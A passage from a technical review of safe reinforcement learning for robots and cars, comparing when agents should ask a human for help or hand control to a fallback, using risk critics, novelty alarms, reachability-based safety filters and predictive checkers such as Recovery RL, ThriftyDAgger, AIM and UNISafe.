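The agent improved when the expert stayed in control long enough to show a whole manoeuvre. Asking for single steps brought no gain, although the agent used the same uncertainty scores. Extending advice to three quarters of training lowered the success rates to 64.2 and 47.1 per cent.

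These figures measure how well the car drives after training, not how many accidents each request for advice prevented. The comparison also has no agent that received equally long blocks of advice at random moments, so it doesn't show how much the timing of the advice contributed to the results.

A final test used the chance score more like a safety trigger. The trained car, now without the expert, braked to a stop whenever the score exceeded its 90th percentile on a validation set. As in Hoel and colleagues' familiar traffic, the signal that stopped the car measured chance rather than ignorance. Success rose from 73.5 to 76.1 per cent in heavy traffic and from 60.7 to 67.2 per cent in the heaviest. The first gain is well within the spread between runs of about 5 percentage points, and the second is only a little larger than it.

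### Uncertainty that makes no difference

In the harmless version of the corridor, every cell has the same $U$ as in the basic version, so the alarm still goes off at cell 3, but here it is false. Looking further ahead, with a larger $\gamma$, can add false alarms because more distant harmless regions can then set off the alarm.

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, argue that an agent should ask only if the answer could improve its decision. Advice is useless in a new state if the same action is best under every plausible value function. Even in a familiar state, a small remaining doubt may determine which of two very different actions is better.

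They tested this in simple grid tasks where a learning agent could ask a small language model what to do. An agent that asked whenever its epistemic uncertainty was high did worse than one that never asked. Its uncertainty exceeded the threshold in practically every state, and the language model's advice was often poor. An agent that always asked, making about 3,400 calls over 60 episodes, also did worse than one that never asked.

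Shihab and colleagues' own agent predicts the possible answers and estimates how much each would change its return. It asks only if a cautious estimate of the average gain exceeds the penalty for a call. On one task it made about 80 calls and earned slightly more than an agent that never asked, and on the other the difference was not significant. But an agent that made the same number of calls at the start of the episodes did about as well, so the gain came from asking rarely, not from choosing the right moments.

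## Learned estimates of the chance of failure

In the harmless corridor, an alarm based on accumulated novelty goes off at the door although nothing bad lies beyond it. A *risk critic*, which many researchers call a *safety critic*, instead estimates the probability of a later failure, given a state and a proposed action. It is usually a neural network and learns from records of earlier runs, so its warnings depend on which failures those records contain.

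### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used a risk critic to protect robots that learn a task by trial and error. The designer defines certain states as violations, for example those in which the robot has hit a wall. With $c = 1$ in a violating state and $c = 0$ in any other, the critic $Q$ should satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

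In a violating state, the second term is zero and $Q$ is 1. In any other state, $Q$ is the discounted average of the values at the next step. If $\gamma$ were 1, $Q$ would be the probability that a violation ever happens.

The robot has two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy chooses actions with low $Q$.

1. Before the robot starts on the task, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded steps, some of which contain violations.
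2. At each step of the task, the task policy proposes an action.
3. If $Q$ for this action exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, the state and action belong to the *recovery set*, and the recovery policy acts instead.
4. Otherwise the robot takes the proposed action.
5. The critic and both policies learn from the result.

The recovery policy fills the mentor's role here.

Thananjeyan and colleagues produced the recorded violations on purpose. For the navigation tasks, they started the agent in random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. They guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. Only 363 of the 20,000 steps recorded for that task contained a violation.

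Step 5 needs a correction because, when the recovery policy replaces an action, the task policy might never learn what its proposal led to and could keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the result as if the proposed action had caused it. Without this change, the agent rarely completed its task.

### How far ahead the critic warns

In the basic corridor, the violation is in cell 6, so an accurate critic gives the step through the door from cell 3 a score of $\gamma^3$. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the settings for one of the navigation tasks, the score is 0.51 and the alarm stops the agent at the door. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the settings for a maze, the score is 0.125, which is below $\varepsilon$, so the alarm doesn't go off until cell 4, where the score is 0.25 and the agent is already behind the door.

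With Thananjeyan and colleagues' settings, even a violation that is sure to happen sets off the alarm only once it is within two to eight steps, depending on the task. That is enough warning for an agent that can turn away from a wall at the last moment. A larger $\gamma$ gives earlier warning, but if it is too large, the estimate rises almost everywhere and no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones.

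The estimate also depends on which policy acts afterwards. Recovery RL trains its critic on the behaviour of its task and recovery policies together. An accurate critic would give the step from cell 2 to cell 3 a score of 0, because the recovery policy could still turn the agent back at the door, so the alarm comes at cell 3, with a lead time of zero.

ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate assumes that the robot carries on alone. In the basic corridor, that makes failure certain from the start, so a fixed threshold would trigger the alarm at cell 0, three steps before the point of no return. The earlier alarm helps a human who needs time to respond. Recovery RL can wait because its recovery policy takes over within a single step.

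### Recovery RL in practice

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. A violation ended the attempt. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding one to each count. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher in simulation than the best of five earlier safety methods, and about three times higher on the real robot than the next best method.

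The ratio suits tasks in which the only consequence of a violation is a restart. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations and one with 999 successes and 99 violations both score 10. If the violations were irreversible, the second agent would have done far more damage.

Performance fell sharply without the recorded violations, but much less when the critic and recovery policy learned only from the recordings. On the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results.

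Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the recovery policy.

| Task | Violations with the recovery policy in control |
|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 95–98% |
| Maze, position known | 83–86% |
| Maze, camera images | 58–72% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot, camera images | 0% |

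In the block task, the critic nearly always raised the alarm, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human in such cases. But they count an alarm that came too late as a failure of the recovery policy, so these figures don't show how often a human could have helped. On the surgical robot, the critic gave no effective warning of the violations that occurred.

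*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) measures lead time more directly, by reporting how many steps ahead its critic predicts a failure. In most cases the critic was about as accurate as SafeFall, an earlier predictor. When the researchers disturbed the robot, the critic's warnings were earlier and more accurate than SafeFall's, especially on uneven ground.

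### ThriftyDAgger's two alarms

ThriftyDAgger hands over control when either its risk estimate or its novelty score is too high. The novelty score is the disagreement among five policies. The risk estimate comes from a critic, which Hoque and colleagues train with a recursion much like Recovery RL's, but to predict success instead of violations.

The discount factor also matters, because it can make a slow success look like a failure. Hoque and colleagues use 0.9999, so a certain success 175 steps away, the longest run they allow in their main task, has an estimated risk of 2 per cent. With 0.99, the estimate would be 83 per cent.

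The designer chooses how often the robot should ask for help, such as on 1 per cent of steps. The algorithm then sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1 per cent of the states the robot has visited exceed each one. Because the two alarms can go off at different times, together they can trigger requests on nearly 2 per cent of steps. In the main task, novelty triggered a handover on 1.15 per cent of steps and risk on 0.79 per cent. Like the percentile rule for the simulated car at junctions, this method compares states only with the robot's own past states.

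The robot gets control back only when its proposed action is close to what the human is doing and its risk is below the median for the states it has visited. This rule is stricter than waiting for the alarm to end, and it keeps the robot from calling the human again a moment later.

Because either alarm is enough on its own, a low risk estimate can't cancel a novelty alarm in a state where the critic is unreliable, and the risk alarm can still go off at familiar bottlenecks, where the novelty alarm wouldn't. A rule that required both alarms would lose both advantages.

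### Comparing novelty with risk

To test each alarm separately, Hoque and colleagues also trained one version with novelty alone and another with risk alone. In the main task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each version started from the same 30 human demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps with a human on call. Hoque and colleagues tested the trained robots first without human help and then with it.

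| Ring task, after training | Novelty alone | Risk alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes without help | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| Successes with help | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Requests per successful trial | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| Requests in all 20 trials | 30 | 12 | 27 |

Without help, the novelty and risk versions could each expect about 10 successes in 20 trials. Asking for help raised this to 18 for the novelty version but only 12 for the risk version. On this task, the reactive trigger prevented more failures than the anticipatory one, but it also led to more requests.

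The figure of 0.33 requests per trial understates how often the risk trigger called the human, because it covers only successful trials. The trigger made about 4 requests in the 12 successful trials and the other 8 in the 8 failed trials, an average of one per failure. So the trigger often called the human and the robot still failed. The counts don't show whether the request came too late or the human gave control back too soon.

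The samples are also small. If novelty and risk worked equally well, a gap at least as large as the one between 18 and 12 would still appear in about 6 per cent of such experiments. The gap between 20 for both alarms and 18 for novelty alone would appear about half the time.

Each version also learned from the help it had requested in training, so the three robots had different policies by the time of the test. The version with both alarms was much better than the others even without help, so its 20 successes reflect a better policy as well as a better trigger. Separating the two effects would require running all three triggers on the same trained robot.

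The versions ranked in the same order on a second task, stacking one block on another. With help available during training, the robot succeeded in 47 of 79 attempts with the novelty alarm alone, 23 of 69 with the risk alarm alone and 111 of 120 with both. But the human also took far more actions during training when both alarms were used, about 4,200, compared with about 840 for novelty alone and about 1,900 for risk alone.

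Neither task tests irreversible errors. A ring trial failed when the robot used up its 175 steps. In a typical risky state, the ring was wedged against the cylinder, but a human who took over could still free it. The simulation also paused until the human pressed a key, so a slow response did no harm. A novelty alarm that goes off after the robot is stuck can succeed here, but it would be useless if it went off behind the corridor's door.

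Hoque and colleagues also had ten people each supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 with the next best method, and the people found more matching cards. This shows that well-chosen requests save human effort, but the study did not test novelty and risk separately.

### Predicting when an expert would step in

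Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that uncertainty is a poor guide to when an agent needs help. In one of their driving examples, the car in front suddenly turned right and the expert saw a need to intervene, but the variance among the agent's policies did not signal the danger. In another, the variance was high enough to trigger a call to the expert while the agent was handling a curve correctly. An agent with a fixed threshold may also keep asking for help in situations it has already mastered.

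Their method, AIM, learns to predict when the expert would disagree with the agent. An expert watches the first two runs and corrects mistakes. AIM then trains a critic to give a value of $-1$ to the expert's own actions and $+1$ to actions of the agent that differ from them by more than a set amount. A second training target spreads these values backwards in time:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \gamma\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

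An action can score highly because it leads to a state where the expert would probably disagree with the agent. Taking the maximum over next actions makes this forecast pessimistic, because it is based on the most objectionable next action rather than the one the agent would choose.

The agent asks for help when the value is higher than 95 per cent of the values for the states it has stored. It takes control back when its action is close enough to the expert's. As the agent improves, it disagrees with the expert in fewer states and the values there fall.

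AIM predicts disagreement, which isn't the same as failure. Hoque and colleagues had criticised earlier methods for the same reason, because a robot arm's movement through empty space can differ from a human's without harm, while the same difference may ruin a grasp.

Cai and colleagues compared AIM with ThriftyDAgger and with EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method that uses only the variance among policies. During training, each agent could use up to 2,000 steps of expert control. The success rates are for the trained agents driving or navigating alone.

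| Method | Driving: success | Driving: expert's share of training | Grid of rooms: success | Grid of rooms: expert's share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 55% | 38% | 36% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 21% | 42% | 27% |
| AIM | 82% | 24% | 63% | 9% |

On a simple test road, after 2,000 training steps, AIM asked for help only near the traffic cones and a roadblock, and by 4,000 steps it had stopped asking. ThriftyDAgger asked along most of the straight road at first and was still asking near the obstacles at the end.

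Cai and colleagues call ThriftyDAgger "uncertainty-based", but the version they tested also had a risk alarm, so only the comparison with EnsembleDAgger concerns uncertainty alone. Removing the backward spread of values from AIM is a better test of anticipation, and it lowered the success rate in driving from 82 to 57 per cent. Looking ahead therefore helped the agent collect more useful lessons, but the result doesn't show how many accidents the requests prevented during training.

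The experts in these experiments were trained neural networks, which intervened whenever their action differed enough from the agent's. *Q-OIL* (2026) collected interventions from people and modeled when they occurred based on the agent's progress over time, rather than its latest action alone. AIM's advantage may be smaller with human supervisors if they tolerate an odd movement and step in only when progress stalls.

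### Waiting for signs of trouble

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a stall in progress as one of the signals for calling a human. A general-purpose model estimates from the robot's camera images how much of the task is complete. The robot calls a human if this estimate drops sharply over a short period or stops rising over a longer one. The same settings worked on eight tasks without retraining the model for each.

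On four real tasks, ThriftyDAgger often raised the alarm in runs that would have succeeded, while Reward-DAgger rarely did. For each alarm, a person judged whether an expert could still have saved the run, and a run counted as a success only if the robot finished alone or the alarm came in time. This is close to asking whether the lead time was at least zero. The published score, however, mixes timely help with the cost of asking:

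$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{success rate with help available}}{1 + \text{share of runs with a request}}$$

A robot that always asks for help in time scores 0.5. On one task, removing two objects from a basket, ThriftyDAgger scored between 0.49 and 0.56 over three rounds, and Reward-DAgger between 0.59 and 0.77. But before further training, the robot succeeded alone in 75 per cent of runs, so it would have scored 0.75 by never asking, more than any of the three methods tested scored in the first round. The scoring gives far too little weight to failures when errors are irreversible.

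Li and colleagues' method avoids many false alarms by waiting for evidence that something has gone wrong. They describe it as "reactive rather than preemptive" and warn against relying on it where failures are hard to recover from. They suggest adding a world model so that the robot can ask for help before it acts.

Earlier help can be worse for training. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fixed moments for an expert to take over in a simulated drawer task, using the same amount of expert data for each. After retraining, the robot succeeded in 42 per cent of runs if the expert had taken over immediately, but in 78 per cent if the expert had waited until step 80. When the expert took over early, much of the data covered movements the robot already knew.

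The simulated expert could complete the task from any of these moments, so waiting carried no risk. When a mistake is irreversible, the robot may learn most from help that comes after the expert can no longer take over safely. A robot that uses the same trigger to request training and to hand over control has to give up some training value to stay safe.

### Dangers missing from the records

A risk critic can fit its data and still miss a danger entirely. If no recorded step contains a violation, $Q = 0$ everywhere satisfies Recovery RL's recursion exactly. So if the records of the corridor end at cell 4, the critic can score the step through the door as 0, as the learned novelty recursion could without its correction.

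ThriftyDAgger's critic is less exposed to this problem because it predicts success. If recorded runs enter a region and never reach the goal from there, training pushes the predicted success towards 0 and the risk towards 1. But the data don't determine the prediction for an action that is not in any recorded run, and the critic may predict success because the action resembles one that succeeded. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that ThriftyDAgger works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk.

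Even a large set of records may contain few of the actions the critic must later judge. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic that learns mainly from a cautious policy, which might never grasp a bag. In use, the critic has to judge a task policy that drags the bag along a table, an action that is rare in its training data. Recovery RL reduces this mismatch by continuing to train its critic during the task, but the agent may have to commit a new kind of violation before the critic can learn from it.

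*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) found that a trained critic made such mistakes, classifying a non-negligible share of unsafe actions as safe. Some of these errors may arise because an action's safety also depends on what the agent does later. *EigenSafe* (2025), another method that learns from labelled failures, may also have trouble telling a safe region from one with little data.

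Collecting failures is hardest when they are irreversible, since each example may destroy a robot or injure someone. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied failures that a robot can't repair by itself, such as breaking a fragile object or pushing it out of reach. They trained a world model on demonstrations of such failures and used it before each action to predict the risk over the next few steps. If the risk was too high, a recovery policy took over. In training on real robots, the method reduced failures that needed a human by 73 per cent and improved task performance by 11 per cent. This is good evidence that short forecasts can prevent serious failures of a known kind, but it doesn't show whether they work for dangers that nobody thought to demonstrate.

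*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) has the critic estimate how much evidence supports its risk prediction. A recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the epistemic uncertainty is too high. On two simulated tasks and one real task, plugging in a USB connector, the robot had 13 to 57 per cent fewer unsafe events than with earlier recovery methods.

The extra signal depends on the proposed action as well as the current state, so it could stop an agent before it takes an untried step through the door. But the recovery policy learns only to reduce the predicted risk and to imitate human recoveries, so when a lack of evidence triggers the switch, its training doesn't specifically reward a return to familiar ground. A designer could instead treat entering the unfamiliar region as a failure and train the agent to avoid any state from which it could no longer stay out of that region.

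## Finding the states from which the unknown cannot be avoided

To keep an agent out of unfamiliar states, a designer has to know where the agent can still avoid them. The designer can find this out with *reachability analysis*, which starts from a set of bad states and works backwards to find every state from which no sequence of actions avoids them. If the bad states are the unfamiliar ones, the method finds the states with *unavoidable uncertainty*, where every course of action leads to an unfamiliar state, though the current state can itself be familiar.

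### Working backwards from failure

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, build on the standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. A *margin function* $\ell(s)$ is negative in the bad states and positive elsewhere. The *safety value* $V(s)$ is the lowest margin the agent will meet from $s$ onwards if it acts as safely as it can. It satisfies the *safety Bellman equation*:

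$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(s')\right\}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Taking the maximum selects the safest action, and taking the minimum keeps the value of the worst state in the run. If $V(s)$ is negative, the agent will end up in a bad state whatever it does.

In the basic corridor, let the margin be $-1$ in the unfamiliar cells 5 and 6, and 1 elsewhere. From cell 4 the agent can only go forward, so $V(4) = \min(1, -1) = -1$. In cell 3 it can stand still or turn back, so $V(3) = 1$. Cell 4 is unsafe although the agent knows it well, and the boundary between safe and unsafe cells is at the door. A trigger that checks the value of the next state rejects the step from cell 3 to cell 4 and allows every earlier step.

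The safety value reflects the door, unlike the discounted sum in the uncertainty Bellman equation. It stays at $-1$ in cell 4 no matter how many familiar cells lie between the door and the unfamiliar ones, because a minimum does not change with distance.

Sums and minima also rank plans differently. Suppose one plan has twenty transitions with a novelty of 0.1 each, and another has a single transition with a novelty of 1.5. Without discounting, the first plan has the higher total, 2 against 1.5, so a summed penalty favors the second. Reachability analysis with a limit of 1 on any single transition accepts the first plan and rejects the second. In a sum of rewards, later gains can also outweigh an earlier disaster, which they should not do if the disaster is irreversible.

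When researchers learn $V$ by reinforcement learning, they put a discount factor back in so that the learning process converges:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(s')\right\}$$

The value then depends on distance again. Behind the corridor's door, a cell $k$ steps before the first bad one has the value $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is positive seven or more steps away, so an agent that is certain to fail in seven steps looks safe. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the final setting Seo and colleagues use, the value stays negative up to about 6,900 steps away.

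### Adding the unfamiliar to the failure set

A computer can solve the equation on a grid if the system has few dimensions and known dynamics. A robot that works from camera images has neither, so it needs a learned world model. This model compresses the images into a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and predicts how an action will change that state. An earlier method, LatentSafe, trains a classifier to recognise labelled failures in these latent states. It then learns the safety value and a fallback policy entirely from simulated runs.

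LatentSafe fails where the world model is wrong. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car must avoid a region that never appears in the training data. When the world model predicts a drive into this region, it has the car jump to a safe place elsewhere, so the filter learns that driving in is harmless.

Their own method, UNISafe, adds unfamiliar transitions to the failure set. Several small networks, five in the robot tasks, each predict a probability distribution for the next latent state. The measure of epistemic uncertainty is

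$$u = H(\text{all predictions pooled}) - \text{average } H(\text{each prediction})$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict the same broad distribution, the outcome is random but they agree about it, and $u$ is 0. If they make narrow predictions in different places, $u$ is large. A transition counts as a failure if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, which conformal calibration sets so that few transitions from held-out runs exceed it. The combined margin is

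$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\left\{\ell,\ \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\right\}$$

with a positive constant $\kappa$. It is negative if the predicted state is a known failure or the transition is too uncertain, so the filter covers both the unfamiliar cells of the basic corridor and the familiar ledge.

UNISafe scores a transition, meaning a state together with an action, because a predicted state can look familiar even when the prediction is wrong. Seo and colleagues tested this with a car trained on 1,000 safe runs and no failures. A filter that measured how common the predicted states were in training kept the car safe in 64 per cent of runs. The figure was 77 per cent for a filter that measured how common the state and action were together, and 97 per cent for one that measured disagreement among the networks. This suggests that an anticipatory trigger may be unreliable if it scores the novelty of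 states alone when those states come from a learned world model.

### When even the fallback is uncertain

In operation, UNISafe can guard any task policy, including a human at the controls:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model predicts the next latent state, and the networks give the uncertainty $u$ of the transition.
3. If $u$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and the safety value of the next state is above a small margin, the robot takes the action.
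4. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses an action. If $u$ for that action is at most $\varepsilon$, the robot takes it.
5. If even the fallback's action is too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for human help.

In the corridor, the filter turns the agent round at cell 3 without calling for help. The agent would halt only if it were already behind the door, in cell 4, where it can't stop. If the unfamiliar cells lay further off, the halt would come late, because step 5 checks only the fallback's next action. The agent could first walk through many familiar cells behind the door, all with negative safety values. The call for help in step 5 therefore mainly covers cases where the earlier check has failed or the agent started in a bad position.

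Seo and colleagues demonstrate the halt on a robot that plays Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. When a block was a different colour, the networks still agreed and the robot carried on. When the scene looked very different from the training images, the robot halted. They give only these examples, with no rate of missed or needless halts.

### Block plucking and Jenga

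In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, both safe and unsafe. The table shows the results over 1,000 random starting positions. "Steps overridden" is the share of steps on which the fallback policy acted.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
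|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only (LatentSafe) | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| COMBO (pessimistic training, no uncertainty estimate) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |

For every 1,000 runs, adding unfamiliar transitions to the failure set prevented about 100 failures, left 70 more runs unfinished and produced 40 more successes. Runs also took an average of 96 steps instead of 70. The share of overridden steps includes interventions that prevented a failure, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

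The version that uses total uncertainty doesn't separate ignorance from chance. Its failure rate was 2 percentage points lower than standard UNISafe's, a gap small enough to be luck, and its rate of unfinished runs was 20 points higher. If the gap is real, a designer should prefer this version only when a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished run, which may well be true of an irreversible error.

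COMBO overrode more than half of the steps and failed as often as the robot with no filter, so frequent intervention alone does not protect a robot. With a second task policy, trained by imitation, LatentSafe even raised the failure rate from 44 to 51 per cent, while UNISafe lowered it to 15 per cent. UNISafe again left many runs unfinished, 28 per cent compared with 4 per cent without a filter.

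The Jenga test used a real robot arm and 720 recorded runs, 90 of which were failures. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, this time with a filter switched on. The tower fell in 82 per cent of replays with LatentSafe and 8 per cent with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that UNISafe catches dangerous actions, but the test doesn't measure how often it would interrupt a good player, because every replayed run had ended in a collapse.

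None of the baselines stops solely because the present state is unfamiliar. Even the versions that use other measures of unfamiliarity feed them into the same backward calculation. The study therefore does not compare stopping at an unfamiliar state with stopping before reaching one. A direct test would keep UNISafe's networks and threshold, remove the safety value, and have the robot stop only when its present state was unfamiliar.

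The benefit also depends on gaps in the data. In a car task with a forbidden circle, Seo and colleagues trained both filters on 1,000 expert runs plus a varying number of random ones. They scored each filter by *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe states. With no random runs, UNISafe scored 84 per cent and LatentSafe 50 per cent, no better than guessing. With 500 random runs, which included many failures, both scored 97 per cent.

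Compressing images into latent states imposes a further limit. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can use only the information the encoder keeps. If a safe transition and a dangerous one look the same after compression, a filter that rarely accepts failures must refuse both. The agent in CoinRun had a similar problem because its network did not represent the coin.

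UNISafe also evaluates an action by its expected result, so an unlucky outcome of a well-understood action can still cause a failure. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty margin and adds a modelled disturbance, so the filter can account for other plausible next states.

### Checking a predicted outcome

UNISafe's backward calculation can in principle reach far ahead, but it needs a learned value function that is accurate over long time spans. A simpler design predicts the next second and checks that prediction for danger. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots whose policy can also generate video. The policy proposes 16 commands, and its video component generates a picture of how the scene will look once the robot has carried them out. A small network then scores the risk from the current camera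 views, the robot's position, the commands and the predicted picture. If the risk is too high, the robot retreats a short way and tries again.

This network learned from about 25,000 short recordings. Shan and colleagues altered expert movements so that the robot hit things or dropped them, and labelled each recording by what physically happened. To measure how much the picture of the future contributes, they retrained the same network with different pictures. The table gives the network's balanced accuracy with each, on actions that the policy itself proposed.

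| Picture of the future | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, current views only | 80.2% |
| Prediction for the policy's usual action | 81.1% |
| Prediction from a separate world model | 83.0% |
| Prediction for the proposed action | 85.3% |
| True outcome from the simulator | 89.9% |

A prediction that ignored the proposed action added only about 1 point, while one made for that action added 5. On a separate validation set, the gain was 8 points for slips and falls but less than 3 for collisions. The commanded position usually shows that the arm will hit something, but only the outcome shows whether an object will slip.

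The version that scored 80.2 per cent in the first row had no prediction of the future, but it still received the robot's proposed commands, so it was not a reactive trigger. The comparison therefore measures how much an explicit prediction helps a checker that already receives those commands.

Balanced accuracy also does not reflect how rare hazardous actions were, at only 96 of the 1,600 proposed. With the predicted picture, the network caught 74 per cent of them and missed about 25. The published scores imply about 50 false alarms, or roughly two in every five alarms.

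Shan and colleagues then let the checker intervene during whole tasks. They made each alternative reject the same share of actions, a control that most of the studies of learned risk estimates lack. Each figure below for hazardous runs comes from 80 simulated runs.

| Method | Hazardous runs, standard scenes | Hazardous runs, varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Random rejection | 18.8% | 25.0% |
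| Checker without predicted picture | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| Checker with predicted picture | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Perfect detector | 2.5% | 3.8% |

Random rejection helped little, so most of the gain came from choosing which actions to reject. In a larger experiment with 400 runs, hazards fell from 27.0 per cent with no check to 16.8 per cent with the checker alone and 10.8 per cent when it also had the predicted picture. On a real robot with staged hazards, 43 of 60 runs were hazardous with no check, 13 with the checker alone, and 6 with the checker and the picture. The checker raised 3 false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles.

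The perfect detector rejected every hazardous action and no others, yet some runs were still hazardous. Those hazards must have arisen outside the accepted actions, for example during a retreat. WAtcher doesn't check whether a safe way out will remain after the next second. Reachability analysis adds that check. In the corridor, WAtcher would approve the step through the door if its forecast ended in cell 4.

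One baseline comes close to a reactive trigger. It learned only from safe recordings and gave a high score to any combination of camera views, robot position and commands unlike those in the recordings. On 1,352 new recordings, it detected 39 per cent of hazards and raised false alarms on 11 per cent of safe actions, while the WAtcher checker detected 92.5 per cent and raised false alarms on 8 per cent. The baseline's score includes the proposed action, so it is closer to the rule of Plaut and colleagues than to a test of the present state alone.

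The checker had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on thousands of examples of the same hazards. When Shan and colleagues left one kind of hazard out of training, the checker caught 61 per cent of cases of that kind on average. It did worst on objects that gradually slipped from the gripper, catching 44 per cent of those cases.

### When uncertainty points the wrong way

UNISafe uses a world model's uncertainty to stand in for dangers that nobody has labelled. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, argues that this uncertainty is a poor signal of risk. In the main experiment, a simulated robot crosses a ten-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It senses distances with a 32-beam laser scanner. At each step, a planner compares 50 candidate action sequences, each ten steps long, and picks the one with the lowest cost:

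$$\text{cost} = \text{distance to goal} + \lambda \times \text{risk}$$

Wang changed only the measure of risk and kept the planner and world model the same. The table shows the share of 200 runs that ended in a collision. A larger $\lambda$ gives risk more weight.

| Measure of risk | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among world models | 26% | 30% | 34% |
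| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The rise from 26 to 34 per cent could be due to chance, given the size of the samples. The evidence is clearer that the other measures helped and the uncertainty penalty did not.

This happened because the models disagreed more in open areas with little training data than near moving obstacles. Once the scanner had detected a moving obstacle, the obstacle's path was easy to predict, so uncertainty near it was low. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and $-0.06$ near moving ones. In this setting, a planner that avoids uncertainty therefore moves out of open space and into narrow gaps, where it can predict the dangers well.

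The finding is consistent with the UNISafe results because the two methods use uncertainty differently. Wang used uncertainty as the only measure of risk, for a danger the designer could define and measure. UNISafe also has a classifier for known failures, and uses uncertainty for the rest. Obstacle distance, the measure that worked best, almost defines a collision, so it offers no protection against a danger nobody has thought of.

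Wang's planner also treated uncertainty as a penalty, which a short route to the goal could outweigh, whereas UNISafe sets a limit that applies regardless of the reward. Seo and colleagues also found such a penalty weak. A policy trained with uncertainty subtracted from its reward failed in 63 per cent of block-plucking runs, and filtering the same policy's actions through UNISafe cut this to 26 per cent.

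The two studies disagree about whether the unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones, which depends on why the data are missing. The car in UNISafe's tests learned mainly from drivers who had avoided the forbidden regions, so the gaps in its data lay where the danger was. In Wang's arena, the gaps were mostly in harmless open space. Seo and colleagues met the same problem in the task with the forbidden circle, where the area outside the map was unfamiliar but safe. They used the car's true position to exempt that area from the uncertainty penalty, because the filter would otherwise have penalized the car for successfully driving away. A designer can't make such an exemption without already knowing which unfamiliar places are harmless.

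Wang limits the claim to settings in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and a small difference in position can mean a collision. Uncertainty penalties work better where the agent sees everything and the cost function changes gradually. Wang recommends checking on held-out data whether a proposed signal tracks the bad outcome before using it. This is good advice for known dangers, but the check requires examples of the outcome, and there are none for a danger that has never occurred.

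### Trusting predictions by their record

A robot could instead judge its world model by how often similar predictions have come true. *DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) leaves the world model unchanged and records every prediction the planner relied on. Once the robot can observe the outcome, the system marks the prediction right or wrong, unless a sensor or position error could explain the mismatch. It sorts the results by operating condition, place and how far ahead the model was predicting.

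Before the robot relies on a new prediction, the system estimates the chance that the prediction will be correct. The estimate combines the record of similar predictions with current signals, including the model's confidence. If the chance is below a threshold, the robot takes another look or plans over a shorter distance.

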